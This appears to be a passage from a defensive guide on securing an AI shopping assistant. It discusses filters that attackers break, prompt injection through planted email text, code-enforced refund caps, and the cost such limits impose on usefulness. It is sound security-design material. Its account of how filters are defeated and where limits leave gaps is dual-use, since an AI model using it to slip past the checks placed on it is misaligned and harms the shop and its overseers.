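Replacing filters regularly is probably wasted effort if returning attackers break each new one within a day or two while newcomers take much longer. The returning attackers are reusing what they know, and they will break another filter of the same kind just as quickly. If newcomers are also fast, the replacements are weak. The shop should also check where its losses come from, since no filter on the assistant will stop a thief who has an employee's password. A rise in wrongly blocked users without a drop in successful attacks suggests that the team is adding narrow rules after each incident.

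### Limits on what an agent may do

David C advises assuming that an attacker will do the worst the agent's tools allow. Suppose the shop therefore lets its assistant issue at most $500 in refunds a day without a person's approval. Thieves can then take no more than $500 a day, even if the shop never replaces the filter again. Scheduled replacement is no longer worthwhile, because replacements, monitoring, bounties and losses during breaks would together cost $1,500 a day.

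The cap is worth having if it costs less than about $1,000 a day in lost usefulness. If staff have to approve 60 refunds a day at five minutes each, and their time costs $30 an hour, the approvals cost $150 a day. The shop may lose more than that from customers who have to wait. A thief could also use up the $500 cap every morning, so every honest customer would have to wait for a person. Staff who approve 60 refunds a day may also stop reading them carefully.

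Other limits reduce an agent's usefulness more. An assistant that can read orders but not change them can't correct an address. One that can't act on instructions in emails is much safer from planted text, but it can't reschedule a delivery when a customer emails to ask. A developer can estimate this loss by counting how many tasks from a past sample the limited agent could still complete. The same test is useful for filters, since some of those in Nasr and colleagues' experiments left the agent able to complete only about half as many tasks.

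Limits enforced by ordinary program code work without having to recognize an attack. For example, a new way of persuading the assistant doesn't raise a refund cap set in code, so the cap doesn't become less effective as attackers learn. The code can still contain a bug, but the developer can usually fix it permanently.

Limits on damage help much less when the answer itself is harmful. The developer of a general chatbot can't put a daily cap on the damage from instructions for making a poison. It can restrict dangerous subjects to users whose identity and work it has checked, but this shuts out honest researchers who can't pass the check, and an approved user may still misuse the access. The developer therefore has to spend more of its budget on monitoring and on backup defenses that differ from the current one.
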